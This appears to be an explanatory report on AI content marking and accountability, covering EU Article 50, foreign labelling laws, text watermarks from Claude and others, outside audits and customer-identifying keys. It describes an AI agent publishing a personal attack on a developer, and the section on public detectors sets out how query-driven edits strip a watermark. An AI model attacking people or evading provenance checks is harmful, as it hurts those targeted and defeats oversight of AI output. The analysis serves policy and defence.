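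The Commission expects agents, including coding agents and bots on social networks, to disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. MJ Rathbun's account stated that it belonged to an AI agent but did not identify the operator. If the same events happened in the EU today, the agent's provider might have to build in both disclosures. That would depend largely on whether OpenClaw counted as a complete AI system or only as a component, because Article 50 does not cover components. An operator who controlled the software could also try to switch the disclosures off.

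A model's claim that it wrote a particular essay cannot satisfy Article 50(2). The Commission requires providers to supply both a mark and a means of detecting it. Even perfect self-recognition would leave the first requirement unmet, because recognising an essay does not add a mark to it.

Under the Code, self-recognition would be a form of forensic detection, which looks for signs of AI origin without relying on a mark. Bontcheva and colleagues allowed such methods as an optional extra but did not consider them mature enough to meet the legal requirements. Claude Fable 5.2's tendency to attribute other companies' texts to Anthropic supports that caution, because a detector that satisfied the Code would have to distinguish the provider's output from other content much more accurately.

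A chatbot can still report the result of a proper check. When someone asks the Gemini app about a picture and the app finds a SynthID watermark, the chatbot is relaying evidence from the watermark. Signatories must indicate, where feasible, whether a result comes from metadata, a watermark, forensic detection or another technique. Users should then be able to tell whether an answer rests on a detector's result or only on the model's own assessment.

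### Labels for deepfakes and unedited text

Providers' marks can be invisible, but deployers' labels must be noticeable without any action by the viewer. Under the Code, a visual label must contain the letters "AI". Video needs the label at the beginning and, where possible, at regular intervals, so that a clip or screenshot is more likely to include it. Audio deepfakes normally need a spoken disclaimer at the start. Films, satire and other evidently creative works can disclose the AI content less obtrusively, for example in the credits.

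The EU also offers free icons that distinguish "generated" from "modified" content. In user tests across several member states, icons with one of these words were clearer and easier to notice than icons without. The distinction gives some protection to a photographer who has used AI to remove a speck of dust, although "modified" alone doesn't show whether the change was trivial. The Code encourages deployers to explain what they changed.

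AI-written text on matters of public interest needs no label if a person has reviewed it or exercised editorial control over it, and if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A company therefore cannot avoid the label by accepting responsibility for articles that nobody has checked. The exception doesn't cover deepfakes or release the AI provider from its duty to watermark the text.

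The Code lets established media organisations rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other signatories must identify who holds editorial responsibility, describe how review works and publish contact details. They don't have to document the review of each text, which makes the exception easier to use but makes it harder for an authority to prove that a particular text was never reviewed.

The EU exception waives the AI label for reviewed text when a person or organisation answers for it, but it does not guarantee that the review will catch mistakes. If EU law had applied in the Ars Technica affair, a reviewed article under the site's name would probably have needed no label, even though it contained fabricated quotations. Readers would have known who was responsible for the article without being told that AI was used.

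### Platforms can still discard the marks

The European Commission "strongly encouraged" online platforms to preserve marks and help people detect AI content, but Article 50 does not require them to do so. The eight platforms in The Washington Post's test would not breach Article 50 merely by stripping a signed record again today.

A company that owns both an AI tool and a platform has different duties for each. Meta must mark the images its AI generates, but Instagram may discard the signed metadata when someone posts one. The Code encourages Meta, as a signatory, to preserve this metadata on its platforms, but does not require it. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, also requires very large platforms to reduce certain risks, and the Commission's guidelines do not change those duties.

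This is probably the largest gap in the European rules. Providers must apply two layers of marking, but the more informative layer can be lost the first time someone shares the file.

### Who has signed, and who enforces the rules

According to the European Commission (2026), 266 organisations had signed the Code by 18 November 2026. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. The signatories for providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that, as the rules took effect, Anthropic was setting out how it would mark Claude's text.

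Amazon, Apple, Adobe, Midjourney, Stability AI and xAI are not on the list for providers. Neither are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba, which all release open-weight models. The list is a poor measure of who marks content, since Adobe is missing from it even though Photoshop supports Content Credentials.

Companies that don't sign the Code must still obey Article 50. According to the European Commission's page about the Code, the Commission and a board of member states' representatives have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Companies that choose another way have to justify their methods, and they may have to compare their measures with the Code's and may receive more requests for information. Signing is simpler, but Bontcheva and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

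Market surveillance authorities in each member state enforce much of the Act. The recent amendment also strengthened the AI Office, a body within the Commission. Its authority now extends to AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. This extension covers the platforms' own AI systems and does not require them to preserve marks on users' posts.

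As of 5 December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a penalty for missing marks. This is weak evidence of how strict enforcement will be, because the transition period for older systems had ended only three days earlier.

### California, China and India

Other governments have divided the duties differently, and some ask more of platforms.

| Law | Who must mark outputs | Who must preserve or pass on marks | Who must offer a public detector |
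|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Providers, including for text | Signatories' AI systems, for metadata on submitted files | Providers |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Large providers, for images, video and audio | Large platforms, from 2027 | Large providers |
| China's labelling measures | Providers, including for text | Platforms must check metadata and label posts | Nobody |
| India's 2026 rules | Services that create synthetic images, video or audio | Those services must not allow removal | Nobody |

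California's law applies to providers with more than one million monthly users. Their hidden marks must include the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. These details support attribution more than the mandatory part of the EU's Code does. Providers must also offer a free detector. A 2025 amendment set these duties to start on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50, and added duties for platforms from 1 January 2027. Large platforms will have to check for provenance data that follows recognised standards, show users what they find and not knowingly remove that data. Providers can face a penalty of $5,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation.

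China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on many kinds of AI content, and hidden labels that identify the provider in the file metadata. Watermarks are optional. Platforms have to check uploaded files for the hidden label and tell viewers what they find. A user can ask a provider for content without the visible label, but the provider must first make the user responsible for labelling it and then keep records for at least six months. These records could help an investigator find the person behind an output.

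India's rules, issued in February 2026, require a visible label and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata with a unique identifier. Large social media companies must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answer. Neither India's rules nor California's require marks on text, so a blog post like MJ Rathbun's would fall outside both.

None of these three laws lets a provider use a model's self-recognition in place of a mark. California requires a detector that finds provenance data in the content. China and India give some weight to a statement about a file's origin, but the statement has to come from the person who uploads the file.

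## Who can check a mark, and who holds the keys

European rules require companies to offer a detector for every kind of mark they use, but a company can limit who can use the one for text. In early December 2026, anyone could check pictures for the marks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI put in them, while very few people could check text for marks.

| Company | Pictures and other files | Text |
|---|---|---|
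| Anthropic | Anyone can check for Claude's signed metadata | Eligible organisations, and some business customers checking their own Claude outputs |
| Google | Anyone can check for a SynthID watermark | No public tool for Gemini's text as of September 2026 |
| OpenAI | Anyone can check images, audio files and PDFs | Access starts with researchers |

When Anthropic explained its text watermark in August 2026, it said it would soon offer a detection service. Aaronson, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, understood this to mean that anyone could check a text. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) objected that only Anthropic could tell whether a text was watermarked. So far, some outsiders can check, but not everyone. Anthropic runs a private preview open to applications from groups such as regulators, law enforcement, media,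 fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. A university can apply to check a student's essay, but the student has no obvious way to check it. Scott Shambaugh would probably have needed a journalist or researcher to check the blog post about him.

Google has published the code for SynthID-Text, but the code cannot find Gemini's watermark without Google's keys. OpenAI began adding a text watermark in the EU in October 2026. Sharma (2026) reported in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* that API customers elsewhere could opt in. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* described text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations".

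### How a public detector helps an attacker

Companies have a good reason to restrict detectors. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens and a green-list watermark, with half the vocabulary green at each step. If 650 tokens are green, *z* is about 9.5. An attacker without access to a detector has to change words at random, and would need about 350 changes to get *z* below a threshold of 4 if the key depends on one previous token.

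A detector that reports exact scores makes the attacker's job much easier. The attacker can change one word at a time and keep only the changes that turn both the new token and the next one from green to red. After 44 such changes, 562 tokens are green and *z* is 3.9. Finding these changes would take roughly 400 to 500 queries, and more in practice because many replacement words would not fit the sentence. Software could make the queries automatically.

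Even if the detector hides its score and shows only "yes" or "no", an attacker could rewrite the text heavily until the result is "no", then restore the original wording piece by piece as long as the result stays "no". A company that runs the detector itself can limit each person's queries and look for this pattern.

But a private detector leaves the company to judge cases in which it has a stake. The company may prefer the detector to find nothing if its model wrote a defamatory article. A student whose essay is wrongly flagged has to rely on the company's own account of how often the detector makes that mistake.

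### Secret, public and limited keys

Most text watermarks use the same secret key to embed the pattern and to detect it. Anyone who has the key can forge the watermark, so the company has to keep the key secret and check text for everyone else. This is partly why the company controls checking.

With a public-key watermark, the company uses a private key to embed the mark and publishes a second key that can only check for it. An accused student could then run the check, and a court could repeat it, without the company's help. However, an attacker can use the same public key to run unlimited checks that nobody sees. The security definitions in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models* require the mark to survive mild changes even when the attacker holds this key. An attacker can still make larger changes and immediately check whether they have removed the mark.

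In August 2026 Huang, Raffel and colleagues (2026), in *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models*, proposed a compromise in which each detection key works only on certain subjects. A company could give a medical journal a key for medical texts that reveals nothing about whether a political essay has a watermark. The method works in four steps:

1. The model writes a draft answer, and a classifier identifies its subject.
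2. Software combines the subject with a master key to produce a key for that subject.
3. The model writes the answer again, with a watermark based on the subject's key.
4. To check a text, a detector identifies its subject and tries to produce the same key. A limited detection key can do this only for the subjects it covers.

Huang and colleagues derive each key from the master key when it is needed. Making a separate key in advance for every combination of subjects would be impractical, since 50 yes-or-no labels would require about 10¹⁵ keys.

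Huang and colleagues tested a prototype on a small Llama model with five subjects. Each key detected between 86% and 98% of the texts on its own subject, but also between 14% and 33% of the texts on other subjects. They attribute these extra detections to the prototype's ordinary false-positive rate, which is far too high for accusing anyone. The method also cannot stop someone from misusing a key on subjects it covers, so a journal editor could still secretly check every medical article by a rival. Its main benefit is limiting the damage from a leaked or misused key.

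### What people disputed about Claude's watermark

Thousands of people argued online about Anthropic's announcement, and the business press reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions. Nemecek and colleagues identified four main claims by users and five assurances from Anthropic, then asked what evidence could settle each one.

| Subject | Users' claims | Anthropic's assurances | Evidence that could settle it |
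|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | The watermark makes writing and code worse | It has no practical effect, and readers cannot notice it | Public tests for the general method; matching outputs from Anthropic for Claude itself |
| Hidden additions | – | There are no hidden characters or extra tokens | Anyone can inspect the text and the token count |
| Privacy | It secretly identifies users | It cannot be traced to a person, organisation or chat | An independent audit of the keys |
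| Removal | It is easy to remove; it is impossible to escape | It survives light editing but not a full rewrite | Public tests for the general method; Claude's own detector, with scores |

Much of the argument confused evidence about SynthID-Text in general with evidence about Claude, whose settings Anthropic has not released.

Some critics objected to the idea of the watermark rather than to any measured loss of quality. 404 Media pointed out that "grey" and "overcast" are different words and that a human writer might have a reason to choose one over the other. But an unmarked model also chooses between them at random. However, outsiders cannot confirm that Claude uses the setting that preserves the model's probabilities.

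Anthropic's assurance about hidden characters is the only one people can test directly on Claude, and their checks have so far been consistent with it. The suspicion goes back to 2025, when people found invisible characters in ChatGPT's output. OpenAI explained them as a by-product of training.

Nemecek and colleagues argue that the two claims about removal cannot both be true, but each could be partly true for different people. A determined user can remove the watermark with a second model, while someone who pastes Claude's answers unchanged cannot turn it off.

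Three further disputes concern wrong accusations: the mark on human writing that Claude has edited, the number of false accusations when detection is used at a large scale, and the burden on non-native English speakers who rely more on AI, which OpenAI warned about in 2024. Testing the first requires a detector that reports scores. Testing the other two also requires companies to publish error rates by language and user group, which no company has done for a text watermark.

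### Five requirements for trustworthy checking

Nemecek and colleagues propose five changes that would let other people verify companies' claims:

1. **Matching outputs and scores.** A company releases outputs from the same model with and without the watermark. It also provides a detector that reports a score and explains which scores count as a match.
2. **Settings.** It discloses which version of the watermark it uses and how strong the watermark is. It also says whether it turns the watermark off in predictable text, and how much text this affects.
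3. **Audits.** An accredited outside body examines who holds the keys and whether customers have separate ones. Detection services publish their error rates and offer a way to dispute a result that does not depend only on the company.
4. **A common test.** Everyone measures watermarks under the same conditions and reports results by language and type of text.
5. **A shared way to ask.** People can submit one text to every company's detector and receive scores with known error rates, while each company keeps its own keys.

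A company could meet the first two requirements on its own. Producing outputs without the watermark only requires changing a setting, so Nemecek and colleagues regard the lack of such evidence as a choice by the companies. The last three requirements need an auditor, an agreed test and a place to coordinate. The European Commission can make common rules binding if it finds the Code of Practice inadequate.

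The first requirement conflicts with the need to stop attackers, because a detector that gives scores is the most useful kind for removing a watermark. Nemecek and colleagues suggest that accredited parties could see scores that the public cannot. They also argue that publishing the settings would not make removal easier, since successful attacks do not use them. This is plausible for the settings they list, but they leave out how many previous tokens the key uses. That number could help an attacker choose a method, but an auditor could examine it in confidence.

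### Testing Claude without the key

Someone without access to a detector can look for signs of a watermark in how a model chooses words. Desyatirikov's audit of Claude, from November 2026, began with a published test in which the model copies a short sentence that ends in meaningless digits and finishes it with one of four fruits. Ten opening phrases and nine sets of digits make 90 prompts, and the test repeats each one many times. A watermark might favour peaches after one set of digits and plums after another, whatever the opening phrase.

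The test worked on a small open-weight model to which Desyatirikov had added SynthID-Text, but it found nothing in Claude Fable 5.1 in any of ten configurations. One configuration was uninformative because Fable nearly always made the same choice.

Desyatirikov found a possible reason for the other failures. SynthID-Text can skip the watermark when a sequence of tokens repeats. If the software also counts the user's prompt as earlier text, digits copied from the prompt will switch off the watermark at the word the test measures. When Desyatirikov built a version that worked this way, the test missed the watermark completely, even though it was still active elsewhere. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude works this way.

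The test can also miss a weak watermark. When the watermark used only one tournament round, the test found it in 7% of trials with 100 responses per prompt, and in 13% with 1,000. A null result therefore rules out only the kinds of watermark that the test could have found, and cannot show that a company has broken its promise to mark its outputs.

In the redesigned test, Fable was asked to remove the spaces between the digits of a 40-digit number, so the unspaced sequence first appeared in its answer. The nine numbers tested differed only in their last digit. Desyatirikov decided in advance to count the result as a detection only if it appeared in Fable but not in Claude Haiku 4.5, which was then unmarked, and if Fable's refusals were not concentrated on particular numbers.

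The main statistical test detected a shift in Fable but not in Haiku. However, refusals made the planned decision inconclusive, and their number in the first round ranged from 78 to 177 depending on the last digit. If Fable's safety filter blocked some answers more often than others, it could have created a pattern that looked like a watermark.

Anthropic later added the watermark to Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which gave Desyatirikov a better comparison. The table shows how much the choice of fruit changed with the last digit, on a scale from 0 to 1.

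| Model | Before marking, September | After marking |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | – | 0.57 (September) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.12 | 0.47 (November) |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 (November) |
| Sonnet 5.5 | – | 0.48 (November) |
| Haiku 5.5 | – | 0.39 (November) |

Sonnet 5 provides the best evidence that the test was detecting a watermark. It received the same prompts in both months and refused none of them, so refusals cannot explain the change. Its pattern across the nine digits also closely matched Fable's (correlation 0.86). But Sonnet 5's result on the main statistical test narrowly missed the threshold for detection, and the comparison assumes that Anthropic changed nothing else about the model. Haiku 4.5 showed no clear shift, even though Anthropic listed it as marked. An auditor who tested only Haiku might have wrongly suspected Anthropic of leaving out the watermark.

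A query to Anthropic's detector could have shown whether the responses carried a mark. Desyatirikov had requested access, but the private preview did not include the audit.

### When a key identifies a customer

Anthropic says that nothing in its watermark or key can reveal who used Claude. A company could break such a promise without changing its method by giving each customer a different key. It could then identify the source of a text by checking which key matched. The text would contain no name or account number, and a reader would notice nothing.

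Nemecek and colleagues say that no outside experiment can distinguish shared keys from separate ones. Desyatirikov's results suggest a partial test, because the similar patterns in several Claude models are what a shared key would produce. Two customers could run the same prompts and compare their patterns. A match would be evidence that they share a key, but only an audit could rule out the company using special keys for selected accounts.

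Checking a separate key for every customer becomes slow for a large service. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) cites a figure of 180 million monthly ChatGPT users and describes a method that avoids checking each user's key. Identifying one person among that many takes only 28 bits, because 2²⁸ is about 268 million. Google's image watermark for partner companies can already carry 136 bits.

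False matches would also increase. If each key had a 1% false-match rate, an unmarked text would match about 1.8 million of 180 million accounts. Keeping the chance of any false match near 1% would require a rate of about 1 in 18 billion per key. For the green-list method, that requires a *z* of about 6.5. A text with 65% green tokens would reach that score in about 460 tokens, so one long blog post could be enough to identify an account.

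Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026), in *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive*, tested how well separate keys reveal the source of an output. They gave 16 simulated customers their own keys and tried nine text watermarks, including SynthID-Text, and three image watermarks. With every method, someone who had the detectors and a list of who held each key could identify the correct customer for at least 96% of outputs.

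Outsiders could sometimes identify the customer without any keys. Aremu and colleagues trained a classifier on green-list texts from known customers, then tested it on new texts. With 4,000 training texts per customer, it identified the right customer 73.0% of the time, compared with 6.25% for random guessing. With 100 texts per customer, the smallest training set, its accuracy was only 11.3%. For one image watermark, accuracy was 91.0%. Accuracy fell almost to chance when all the customers shared a key or when there was no watermark, so the classifier had learned the effects of the keys and not differences in the prompts.

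The result points to a risk in using separate keys, but it doesn't show that strangers can identify Claude users. Few people publish 4,000 texts that an observer can reliably connect to one account. The green-list key also depended on only one previous token, which makes it easier to learn which tokens the key favors. Aremu and colleagues expect watermarks that preserve the model's probabilities to reveal less to outsiders, but they have not tested this.

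In another experiment, a classifier correctly flagged all 100 texts from one chosen customer, but it also flagged 48 of 1,500 texts from the other customers, or 3.2%. If the chosen customer had written 100 of 100,000 anonymous posts, the same error rates would produce about 3,200 false matches, and only 3% of the flagged posts would be by that customer.

Companies already log which account sends each request, but Aremu and colleagues argue that separate keys add information because a watermark stays in the text wherever someone publishes it, while a log stays with the company. If police received the keys and the list of customers for one investigation, they could keep identifying those customers' later writing. Changing the keys regularly would limit this only if the police could not connect the old keys to the new ones.

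Separate keys for each customer could also have helped Shambaugh. If the companies behind MJ Rathbun's models had used them, a long enough post from one model might have led to the operator's account. The same system would let a government look for the author of an anonymous complaint about officials. A shared key prevents both uses. Aremu and colleagues therefore want companies to disclose whether customers have separate keys, how long the keys last and who can use the detector.

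### Contesting a result

A person who wrote an essay without AI could dispute a watermark match as a coincidence. To judge that argument, an independent expert would need the exact text the university submitted, the score, the threshold, the number of keys checked and the false-positive rate for similar writing, none of which is included in a bare verdict of "watermark found".

Checking the accused person's older work would also help. If essays they wrote before the model existed also score unusually high, their favourite phrases probably happen to match the key. The accused person cannot run this comparison without the company's detector.

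Another defence is that the mark is genuine but AI had only a minor role. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press releases written by people could carry an AI signature after Claude cleaned them up. Holland & Hart's *Claude Leaves a Mark* made the same point about legal briefs that lawyers send to Claude for proofreading. Anthropic says that light proofreading leaves little or no detectable mark, so it would be hard to attribute a strong score throughout a long brief to light proofreading alone. Such a score would be consistent with a translation, and the lawyer could show the original-language draft.

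The detector's result cannot show which of these explanations is correct, so drafts and editing histories may be more useful than a second scan. They would also help someone whose text Claude really did edit, but to which someone else later added a damaging sentence.

Nemecek and colleagues point out that a wrongly accused person can currently challenge the result only through tools the company controls. A signed report from the detector, which the Code of Practice requires companies to offer, would prove what the company found but not that the finding was right. An outside body with its own access to the detector could repeat the check and test the company's stated error rates. It could serve people on both sides of a dispute, including someone who believes the company has wrongly denied producing a harmful text.

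### Auditing a model's own answer

A model's statement that it wrote an essay would need a similar audit. Instead of matching outputs, the auditor would use a collection of texts by the model, other models and people, with the authors' names hidden. The model would have to give a probability that it wrote each text, and the auditor would measure how often its claims were right.

The provider would also have to preserve the model's files, instructions and sampling settings, because whoever runs a model can change its answer. The auditor could record a hash of the files and instructions, then confirm before each dispute that nobody had changed them.

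Asking a model whether it wrote a text has one advantage over using a private detector, because an accused person with access to the same model can repeat the question. However, someone who wants to disguise a text could also ask, restyling the text until the model answers no. A company can limit queries to a watermark detector, but it cannot easily stop customers from asking its public chatbot this question.

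False positives would be harder to predict for self-recognition than for a watermark, because no theory gives even a rough estimate of how often a model will mistake other writing for its own. An auditor would have to test the model on about 300 suitable texts without a single error to show with 95% confidence that it wrongly claims fewer than 1% of other texts, and on about 30,000 to show a rate below 1 in 10,000. A new model or a different system prompt would require a new test. Claude Fable 5.2, which wrongly attributed about 13% of other companies' texts to Anthropic, would probably make its first mistake within 20 such texts.

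## Does knowing the source make anyone accountable?

If an audit confirmed that a particular model had produced a harmful text, accountability would still require someone to explain how it happened, face questions and perhaps pay compensation. Whether anyone has to do this depends on relationships between people and institutions, and testing the text cannot create those relationships.

### Accountability as a relationship

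Bovens's 2007 article about the European Union's institutions, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, which can be a person or an organisation, has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a court, an auditor, a parliament or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences, such as a fine or a damaged reputation.

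Transparency alone doesn't meet this definition, because people can publish information without having to answer to anyone about it. The anonymous operator of MJ Rathbun publicly explained how the agent had worked, but nobody could make the operator answer questions, and it is hard to impose consequences on someone whose name is unknown. Ars Technica came much closer to accountability when it admitted under its own name that it had published fabricated quotations.

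Identifying the source of an output is an early step in holding anyone accountable for it. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Olsen's description of accountability, which includes establishing facts, assigning causality, judging conduct against standards and being able to punish wrongdoing. Knowing that Claude produced a text helps with the first two, but it doesn't establish whether the person who prompted Claude, the business that deployed it or Anthropic did anything wrong.

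### The argument for self-recognition

Bai and colleagues call self-recognition "a prerequisite for ownership, which enables accountability". Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To be accountable, a party must own its successes and mistakes.
2. To own an output, a party must recognise it as its own.
3. Therefore, nobody can hold a model responsible for outputs that it does not recognise.

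The ten models tested mostly failed to recognise their own texts, so the conclusion would apply to all of them. On this argument, accountability requires self-recognition, but a model that recognised every text it wrote might still not be accountable.

The first premise is plausible in only one sense of "accountable". *Two Concepts of Accountability* by Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. The virtue is a quality of people and organisations that behave well, and owning mistakes is clearly part of it. The mechanism is an arrangement that lets a forum hold an actor to account, even without the actor's agreement. For example, a company that denies every fault can still lose a lawsuit. Bai and colleagues support their premise by pointing to the role of accountability in human trust, which mostly concerns the virtue, but their conclusion about holding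 a model responsible requires the mechanism.

The second premise conflicts with how people treat forgotten acts. In *Madison v. Alabama*, Kagan (2019) wrote for the US Supreme Court that not remembering a crime does not by itself make it unconstitutional to execute someone for it. The prisoner, Vernon Madison, had dementia. According to UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*, what matters is whether the prisoner has a "rational understanding" of why the state wants to carry out the sentence. The case is a clear example of an institution holding someone to account for an act he could not remember, but it concerned the punishment of a man already convicted, so it doesn't provide a general theory of responsibility.

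Someone who has forgotten sending a rude email can find it in their sent folder, accept that they wrote it and apologise. Similarly, a provider could show a model a log of its earlier answer, and the model could correct the answer without recognising the style.

A model that recognised its own output would still lack the knowledge a human author usually has. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a collection of tests of language models, calls self-recognition "amnesic authorship attribution" because it relies on statistical regularities instead of memory. A human confession can be valuable because the person may remember why they acted and who else was involved. A model that recognises its own style cannot provide these details, so its answer is closer to a handwriting expert's opinion than to a confession.

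Company liability is a further problem for the second premise. A car maker can be liable for a faulty brake, even though the brake recognises nothing and the employees may need a serial number to identify it. A defender of the premise could reply that the company recognises the brake through its records, but then an AI provider's records should be enough too.

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would be of limited use because it concerns only the model. A model has no money to pay a fine. Its provider could retrain or withdraw it, but the provider and its customers would bear the loss. It is unclear what consequences a model could face, however well it recognised its own outputs.

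### Where recognising one's own work might help

Bai and colleagues could defend the more modest claim that self-recognition might help models behave in ways that make it easier for the people responsible for them to answer for the results. For instance, a model may need to correct its own mistakes, and AI agents that work together need to distinguish their own tasks and decisions from their partners'.

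Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested error correction in 14 open-weight models that lacked special training in step-by-step reasoning. Each model saw the same mistake in two places. In one version, the user's message contained it, such as a claim that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, Tsui inserted it into the model's own reply and let the model continue. Tsui then calculated a "blind spot" for each model:

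blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in the model's reply / success rate with the error in the user's message)

The models' average blind spot was 64.5%. A model would have a blind spot of 65% if it reached the right answer 80% of the time when the user made the mistake, but only 28% when the mistake was in its own reply. The models could often correct an error in the user's message but left the same error alone when it appeared in their own reply.

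This result counts against the claim that models need to see a text as their own in order to correct it, because these models did better when the error seemed to be someone else's. However, Tsui limits the finding to a text's role in the conversation, not its authorship, because the experiment could not vary whom the error was attributed to separately from where it appeared. Models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors they had really made when the text was presented as the user's. The most effective remedy for the inserted errors was adding the word "Wait" after them, which reduced the blind spot by 89.3% and did not require the model to recognise its own writing.

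The case for self-recognition is stronger when agents work together. In *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (2026) gave two copies of a model different priorities for choosing a delivery service, such as speed and reliability. One copy could read the other's cache, the internal data a model stores as it processes text. When Xu asked that copy which priority it had been assigned, it named the other copy's in about 49% of answers. The result was almost the same for Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. An assistant that made this mistake while negotiating for a customer could pursue the other side's goals and report them as the customer's own.

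The models' own reports could not reveal the problem. The models were about as likely to report that someone had inserted another participant's memory when Xu linked them to a copy of their own memory as when Xu linked them to another participant's. When the partner sent a signed text message instead of its cache, neither model ever mistook the partner's priority for its own.

The signature was only part of the reason. The cached text had also named its owner, but that didn't prevent the confusion. When the message was unsigned, Llama still made no mistakes, and Qwen made mistakes in 14.6% of answers. The messages were also shorter than the cached material, and they came after the receiving model's own instructions instead of overlapping with them. Xu found that moving the cache in front of those instructions cut the error rate to 5.0% for Qwen but only to 43.4% for Llama.

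The experiment tested small models on questions about their instructions, so it doesn't show whether more capable agents would confuse their own finished work with a partner's. It does show that telling one's own material from a partner's is a real engineering problem. Developers can reduce it by having agents exchange signed messages, which also leave a record that a person can check. Self-recognition might still be worth improving for such tasks, but none of this makes the model the right party to hold accountable for a mistake.

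### When everyone can blame someone else

Holding people responsible instead of the model does not guarantee that any of them deserves it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) applies the philosopher Andreas Matthias's idea of a "responsibility gap" to language models. Such a gap opens when a learning system causes serious harm but no single person is clearly fully responsible. Engineers, product designers, providers, platform owners and users all influence a chatbot, but none of them controls a particular answer, so each can blame the system's complexity or someone else.

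The attack on Scott Shambaugh fits this description. The companies whose models the agent used had not chosen its target. OpenClaw's developers had supplied general software, and the operator denied reading the post before it appeared. Proving which model wrote the post would not have settled how much blame each of them deserved.

*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) lists four gaps, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Roughly, and in order, they mean that nobody is to blame, nobody can explain the harm to the people affected, nobody has to explain it to public institutions, or nobody takes on the duty to prevent it. Only the culpability gap depends on fault. A government could narrow the others by requiring someone to keep records, answer questions and reduce risks, even where nobody intended any harm.

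Other writers doubt that sharing responsibility must weaken it. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) argues that many parties can be responsible to different degrees, and that an institution bears responsibility if it lets AI outputs into important work without checking them. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) adds that several parties may share responsibility as long as outsiders can still identify who is responsible for what. That condition often isn't met. *LAAF* (2026), a survey of accountability for language-model applications, reports that deployments routinely lack a named accountable actor, a traceable record of how an output was produced and a defined route to correction and redress.

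These failings are easier to fix than the philosophical problem. A company can name a responsible person before it launches a chatbot, even if nobody can explain why the model produced a particular word. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) likewise treats who is responsible as something people have to decide as the technology becomes part of everyday life.

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* settles part of the question. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI did so autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts, which dates the rule to 1 January 2026, says it rests on the reasoning that if AI cannot be accountable, the people and organisations behind it must be.

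The rule removes one defense but doesn't make anyone automatically liable. Defendants can still dispute that they caused the harm or could have foreseen it. If Shambaugh sued the operator under California law, the operator could not argue that the agent had acted alone, but could argue that nobody would have expected an agent that submits code to publish a personal attack. Shambaugh would also have to find out who the operator was first.

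People generally deserve moral blame or criminal punishment only for things they could control, which is a convincing reason not to blame or punish them for an output they neither chose nor expected. It is a less convincing reason to excuse them from paying compensation or repairing the system. Someone has to bear the cost of the harm, and those who chose to run the system usually have a weaker claim to be spared than the person it injured.

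### What a mark leaves open

A watermark or signed record does not require the model to recognise anything, but it shows at most that a system was involved in producing the content, which is different from authorship. Anthropic says a detected mark is "not fully conclusive" even as evidence that Claude processed the content. It adds that people may later change marked content or combine it with other material.

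A mark also doesn't indicate intent or truth. Claude's watermark would be the same in a novel, a sincere mistake and a deliberate lie, because the key affects only the choice of words. Anthropic says its watermark doesn't change who owns an output or who is legally responsible for it. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out that the watermark satisfies Anthropic's duty as a provider but not a client's separate duty to disclose certain AI content to readers.

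Better detection of a model's involvement would still not establish authorship. *Watermarks are not the solution* (Earp et al., 2026) argues that even a technically perfect watermark might correlate poorly with how much a person contributed intellectually. A scientist who spends two years on an experiment and has Claude translate the paper will submit a heavily marked text. A student who gets an entire argument from Claude and rewrites it by hand may submit one with no mark. In both cases, the detector's result would mislead a university trying to find out who did the thinking.

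In *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, Germani and Spitale (2026) also criticised treating AI-generated content as if it were disinformation. They define disinformation by the intention to deceive, which a person can have with or without AI. Labelling content only as "AI-generated" could make people distrust an AI-generated animation that explains medical data accurately and be less wary of an unlabelled quotation that a human writer invented. Someone could also forge a mark on an authentic document to discredit it.

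Germani and Spitale also question whether a single label can describe work that people and AI produce together. Their examples include a newsroom that uses AI to transcribe interviews, summarise background documents and suggest headlines, while editors choose, rewrite and check what they publish. A mark in the finished article would not show which of these tasks AI did. In their view, authorship requires intention, the ability to justify claims and a willingness to answer for the outcome, so it remains with people.

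Germani and Spitale consider two objections. The first is that labels deter deception. They accept that this may be true of careless or low-effort deception, but they think the harms outweigh this benefit, because labels also stigmatise honest users and create false confidence in unmarked content. The second is that the public wants to know when AI is involved. Germani and Spitale reply that people mainly want to know whether a quotation is real, whether someone checked a claim and whether experts reviewed the work. They therefore favour short statements of how the author used AI and verified the result, and teaching people to judge evidence and spot manipulation.

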